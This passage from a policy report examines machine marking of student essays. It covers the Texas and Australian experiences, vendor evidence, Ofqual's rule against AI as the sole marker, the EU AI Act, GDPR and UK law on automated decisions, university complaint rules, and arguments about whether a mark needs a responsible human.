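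The teacher could catch the Lowell error because the school received the essays along with their scores. That will change for younger pupils. Massachusetts DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* explains that from spring 2027, the tests for grades 3 to 5 will have one- or two-paragraph answers instead of essays. The state will still score them with both software and people, but it won't release individual pupils' answers to these questions. A teacher in those grades who found a score surprising couldn't compare it with what the pupil wrote.

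Under the Massachusetts DESE schedule for 2026, problems reported after the checking period closes will not change student reports or official school results.

### Why Australia decided against machine marking

Australia planned to use machine marking for the writing test in NAPLAN, its national literacy and numeracy tests, but ministers scrapped the plan before marking began. The national curriculum authority, ACARA, had announced the plan almost three years earlier, as the tests moved online. In one version, described in The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped*, a computer would first mark alongside people to show that its marking was as reliable and valid as theirs.

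Teachers' groups opposed the plan, and New South Wales's education minister, Rob Stokes, ruled it out for the state's schools. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, Perelman (2017) disputed ACARA's evaluation of the software. In December 2017, Australia's education ministers, meeting as the Education Council, decided not to use machine marking for NAPLAN writing.

iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* reports that the ministers were responding to calls from teachers' groups. The council's announcement, quoted in NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018), doesn't say that the software was inaccurate. It set no end date and left any change to a future decision of the council, informed by further research. The ministers didn't rule out trying again.

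Australian teachers had nearly three years to object before any machine score counted, whereas Texas announced its system in September 2023 and was using it by December. Publishing blind comparisons of human and machine scores on the redesigned questions beforehand would have given both sides in Texas better evidence than a count of zeros, although better consultation wouldn't have made the engine more accurate.

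### Evidence from those who run or sell the tests

Most published evidence on these systems comes from the agencies that run them or the companies that sell them, but some of it is useful. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that every question met the agency's standards on a random sample of answers, which is a stronger check than scoring only the doubtful ones. The engine did poorly on low-confidence answers, which is expected if the software is sending the right ones to people. But these results don't show how well the engine scored later tests, and the third-grade rescores came a year afterwards.

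Agreement figures also depend on which essays are included. ACT (2026), which runs an American college entrance test, used about 14,000 essays with valid human scores to train and validate its essay-scoring engine. It left out essays that people had given a special code instead of a score, which were less than 1% of the total. That is reasonable for training a model, but the agreement figures therefore don't show how the engine handles these unusual answers.

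A fairness test can miss bias in small groups. The contractor for the Rhode Island tests checked for bias in any group with at least ten essays scored by both a person and the engine. It flagged a group only if the average gap between human and machine scores was at least 0.125 standard deviations and statistically significant. If the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.85, a group of ten would need an average gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations to be significant, even before the contractor's correction for multiple comparisons.

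Rescoring data are valuable because they come from outside the company's own tests, but the agency still decides what to release. Breaking the data down by grade and by whether a person or the engine gave the first score, with unsuccessful requests included, would show whether the engine's scores are raised more often than people's. Blind rescoring of a random sample of unchallenged answers, with scores allowed to fall as well as rise, would show how many errors went unreported.

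## What do laws and exam rules require of the person who decides?

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all the exam boards it regulates to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, so an English exam board could not score essays the way Texas does.

### Ofqual's rule on AI as the sole marker

Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker comes from general conditions that exam boards already had to follow. Ofqual's *Section J* defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which involves using criteria to judge what level a student has reached. Condition H1.1, quoted in Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors*, requires boards to make sure, as far as possible, that assessors understand the criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners'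 work* (2023) explains to colleges that AI marking alone doesn't fit the definition because an assessor has to be a person who can make judgements.

Ofqual (2024) interprets its conditions as requiring a "human based judgement" in marking decisions. The word "person" alone doesn't establish this, because Section J also defines "person" to include companies and other bodies unless the context suggests otherwise. A company might therefore try to call itself the assessor and leave the marking to its software, though the reference to making judgements counts against this reading.

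Ofqual also gives a precautionary reason, that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. Better software could remove much of this concern, but its first reason would stand until Ofqual changed its conditions or its interpretation of them.

The rule covers only regulated qualifications, such as GCSEs, A levels and many vocational courses. Universities set their own rules for marking degrees. Ofqual also doesn't count a program as AI if human experts set its marking scheme and it can't adapt beyond that scheme, so a machine can still mark multiple-choice papers.

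A ban on AI as the *sole* marker doesn't settle how much a person has to do. Williamson calls this "a key regulatory question" but doesn't answer it. Some exam bodies have answered it for work that college staff mark themselves. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* requires assessors to review every submission in full and check the AI's output for errors and bias. City & Guilds accepts that this will take back some of the time saved. Colleges must also explain the AI's role to students and let them complain if they think the AI led to an unfair result. City & Guilds suggests, but doesn't require, letting students opt out.

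NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* sets the same requirement to review submissions in full. Colleges don't need NCFE's permission to use AI in marking, but they must tell NCFE that they use it. They can make their own decisions about formative work. NCFE's own examiners don't use AI assistance on the assessments they mark. A tutor who approved 100 marks without reading the scripts would breach either body's rules.

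Swanson reports that New York City's public schools have broader guidance, under which AI must not replace educators' decision-making. This covers a teacher's everyday decisions as well as formal exams, but it is less specific than a requirement to read every submission, so a teacher who approves each mark after a glance could claim to have made every decision.

### The July 2026 update and the reply to it

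Ofqual updated its 2024 paper on 16 July 2026 but wrote that its regulatory approach "remains the same", so AI still can't be the sole marker. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces Ofqual's notice.

The emphasis of Ofqual (2024) did change. The revised summary mentions efficiency, productivity and economic growth, and its first aim is to enable safe innovation with AI. Ofqual also now addresses the paper to the business secretary, along with the ministers for education and technology. RM, which is adding AI marking to its exam software, welcomes the update in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, but notes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

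The e-Assessment Association (eAA), a professional body for people who work in digital assessment, argues that regulation should change as evidence comes in. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, which is why exam boards already use double marking and moderation. On this view, the right question is whether AI can make the existing process more accurate and fairer.

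The comparison with human marking is fair, and Ofqual's own definition of reliability mentions inconsistency among human assessors. The association's main evidence is weaker. The association describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of answers, with low-confidence answers going to people. It doesn't name the subject, the length of the answers or the mark scale, and 91% agreement on one-mark questions would be little evidence of how well AI marks essays.

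Ofqual's rule also lets exam boards gather better evidence. A board can have software mark scripts that people are marking anyway and publish a comparison of the results, without giving any student a machine's mark. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as promising for checking human marking and training new markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

### The EU AI Act

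The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk and attaches duties to them. Annex III lists systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes, at every level of education, as high-risk. This includes systems whose evaluations steer a student's learning, so a program that marks practice essays to choose the next exercise can be high-risk even if its marks never count towards a result.

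Whether tutors mark before or after the software runs can change how the system is classified. A listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only looks for departures from a person's earlier pattern of decisions and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that learns a teacher's grading pattern and checks afterwards for anomalies. A department might therefore avoid most of the duties if tutors mark first and the software then flags unusual marks, but probably not if the software proposes marks. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things about them, and a regulator could decide that some marking software does this.

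Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

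Awareness may not achieve much. Puppart and Aru, for example, reported in a preprint that a short AI-literacy course did not reduce over-reliance. The Act also doesn't require a tutor to read each script. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for marks.

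Under the Act, an institution has to tell students when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If a decision significantly affects students and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they also have the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these duties applies to marking software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the legal duties of a developer, which are much heavier than those of a user. A university that officially adopts an ordinary chatbot for marking could therefore take on these duties. The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use the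 system's output, but it would not usually cover a British university marking its students in Britain.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Data protection law already applies to marking. In a 2017 case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

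A mark that determines whether a student gets a degree would very likely count as significant, but a mark on a weekly exercise probably wouldn't. The EU's data protection regulators give university admissions as an example of a significant decision. They also warn that organisations can't avoid Article 22 with a token human check. The person checking needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, which surely includes the student's answer.

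In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank, which hadn't calculated it, would be unable to.

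The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to the refusal of a loan. The ruling suggests that having a person make the final decision isn't enough if that person nearly always defers to the score, though a court might treat marks differently from loans. A department whose tutors keep 98 of every 100 machine marks would look similar, but the tutors might have kept those marks because they read the scripts and agreed. The department would therefore need evidence of what the tutors did, as well as the acceptance rate.

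Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

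UK law is also more permissive. It generally allows significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells the people affected and lets them comment, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which a trainee nurse's reflective essay could easily contain.

Suppose a tutor has 100 final essays on charging drivers, and the marks count towards a degree. The table gives a likely reading of the UK test, though a court could disagree.

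| What the tutor does | Is there meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| Approves all 100 marks without opening an essay | Almost certainly not |
| Reads the program's reasons but not the essays | Doubtful |
| Reads each essay and changes marks where necessary | Probably |
| Marks each essay before seeing the program's mark | Yes |

In the first case, the click doesn't change who decided. An EU university would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and consent would be hard to rely on because few students feel free to refuse their examiner. A British university could lawfully use the marks if it provided the safeguards. But a university that believes its tutors decide every mark has no reason to tell students that software did, so it could break the law by failing to provide safeguards it didn't know it owed.

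Selective review is harder to classify. If software accepts the marks for 600 of 1,000 short answers, nobody is involved in those 600 marks. But each mark is a small part of a student's result, and a tutor will usually have marked other answers by the same student, so the overall result isn't solely automated. This argument doesn't apply when the whole assessment is one essay and the software accepts its mark.

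### Academic judgement in university complaints

A student in England who is unhappy with a university's final response to a complaint can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA can look at whether the university followed its procedures and treated the student fairly, but under the Higher Education Act 2004 it can't review any part of a complaint that concerns "matters of academic judgment", such as what mark the work deserved. Judges have also declined to say what mark or degree class a student deserves.

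The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". If a tutor gives the charging-drivers essay a 1 and the student thinks it deserves a 2, the OIA doesn't have the expertise to decide who is right. But a judgement doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can investigate whether the tutor read the essay, because that doesn't require expertise in transport policy.

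In the Wonkhe commentary *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (October 2026), Jim Dickinson, an associate editor at the higher education website, argues that AI could weaken universities' protection from appeals. He reasons that the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Students can't dispute that view, but whether anyone formed one is open to dispute, because "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact. The OIA has not adopted this argument, but its draft of a new scheme seems to support it by defining academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the right expertise can make.

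In the closest case so far, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA sided with the university, accepting that it could reasonably trust the marker's description of how they had marked the work over the result from an AI-detection tool. Dickinson argues that the marker's account will have to change once the university makes AI an official part of marking.

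Dickinson also argues that checking an AI's first pass saves time only if academics don't redo the thinking, and that the judgement is then no longer theirs. This is too strong, because a tutor can read the whole essay, agree with the proposed mark, and still save time on writing comments. The proposed mark may well have influenced the tutor, but the tutor has still made a judgement, and it isn't clear that the OIA would see it differently. The argument works much better against the tutor who approved 100 marks without reading the essays, because that tutor formed no expert opinion for the rule to protect. Even then, the OIA wouldn't set a new mark itself, but would more likely recommend that the university have someone mark the work properly.

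By contrast, Times Higher Education's *How should assessors use AI marking and feedback* assumes that students still can't challenge academic judgement when AI is used in marking. In its framework, the human assessor keeps ultimate responsibility for every mark. But naming a tutor as responsible doesn't show that the tutor judged anything. A university that wants to rely on the rule would do better to keep evidence of the tutor's judgement for each script, such as a mark entered before the AI's or a short note giving the reasons for the mark.

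### What students and staff think

According to Dickinson, students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when surveys ask whether academics should be able to use AI in marking. Dickinson doesn't give this much weight, because the questions rarely specify the kind of marking or whether a person takes part, and don't mention what else the university could do with the money.

*The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) cites studies of South African and South Korean students that found distrust of AI grading, and other research in which students missed a personal touch in AI feedback. Copeland, who works in quality assurance at a business school, warns that such distrust could damage a university's reputation. Many of these students use AI constantly but consider it unreliable, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain their objection to AI marking.

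Students who see the process up close can be more relaxed about it. Swanson's pupils know that he built his grading tool, and he finds that they care mostly about fast feedback, a clear rubric and a fair grade. They are also quicker to report a mistake by the AI than to tell Swanson that he owes them ten points. This is one teacher's impression of his own classes, but it suggests an advantage in telling students which comments and marks began as machine drafts.

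AI marking appeals to staff because their marking workload is heavy. Copeland works out that a lecturer who gives 200 words of feedback on each of 50 essays of 1,500 words reads and writes 85,000 words in total, nearly the length of George Orwell's *1984*. But Copeland also thinks that students who receive AI-drafted feedback with little input from their lecturer miss out on expertise they came to university for. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, makes the related point that teachers learn what their students understand by reading the work first-hand. The university leaders whom Wonkhe interviewed with the study-support company Studiosity singled out staff use of AI in marking as a problem, mainly because it sends a mixed message to students whose own use is restricted. An administrator at Swanson's school liked that the tool forces teachers to write a rubric for everyday work, but wanted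 parents and students to know about the tool, so it belongs in the syllabus.

### Does a mark need a responsible person?

The first argument for human responsibility is that a student who asks why an essay got a 1 should get an answer from someone who knows. Ofqual objects that even experts can't explain how an LLM arrived at a particular mark, and that its explanations may be unreliable. Human markers can't fully explain their marks either, and two of them may reach the same mark for different reasons. But a student can ask a tutor a follow-up question, and the tutor can reread the essay and admit to having missed a paragraph. An LLM can write a similar reply, but it may have little to do with how the mark was produced.

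Students' right to challenge a mark is a stronger argument for human review. Ofqual treats this right as a basic principle of public trust. Running the program again isn't a proper appeal, because Claude and Gemini gave the psychology assignments almost the same marks every time, including the wrong ones. A student needs a second opinion that doesn't repeat the first one's errors, from someone with the power to change the mark. A program can still give the first mark, but the institution needs to keep people who are able to mark. Williamson lists the loss of that expertise among the risks of AI marking, since examiners learn to judge work by marking a lot of it.

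Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, bases the argument on trust. Students sit exams on the understanding that trained examiners will judge their work, and employers and universities rely on the results. In Bauckham's view, even a technically perfect system would fail if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible when it went wrong. This is a good reason to change slowly and openly, but a weaker reason never to change, because expectations can shift and some of the present trust may rest on a belief that human marks are more exact than they are. In Ofqual's own figures, the chance of getting the "definitive" grade in one English qualification was only just above 50%.

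The case for machine marking is strongest where human examiners are inconsistent. Two students who write equally good essays can get different grades because different examiners marked them, and neither student can do much about it. If a program made fewer and smaller errors than examiners do, insisting on human marks would give more students the wrong grade for the sake of having someone to hold responsible. Williamson accepts principled arguments for machine marking in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards, but finds that the evidence so far doesn't support a general case for it.

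However, fewer errors wouldn't guarantee a fairer exam. In a hypothetical exam with 1,000 candidates, 200 write in a second language. Human markers give 150 candidates the wrong grade, spread evenly, so 30 of them are second-language writers. A program gives only 100 candidates the wrong grade, but 80 of them are second-language writers. The program is more accurate overall, but it gives 40% of second-language writers the wrong grade, compared with 15% under human marking.

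The program's bias could be easier to fix than the same bias in hundreds of examiners, because the exam board would have only one marker to correct. But the board would first have to find the bias, which requires independent human marks, a record of which students belong to the group, and someone assigned to look for it.
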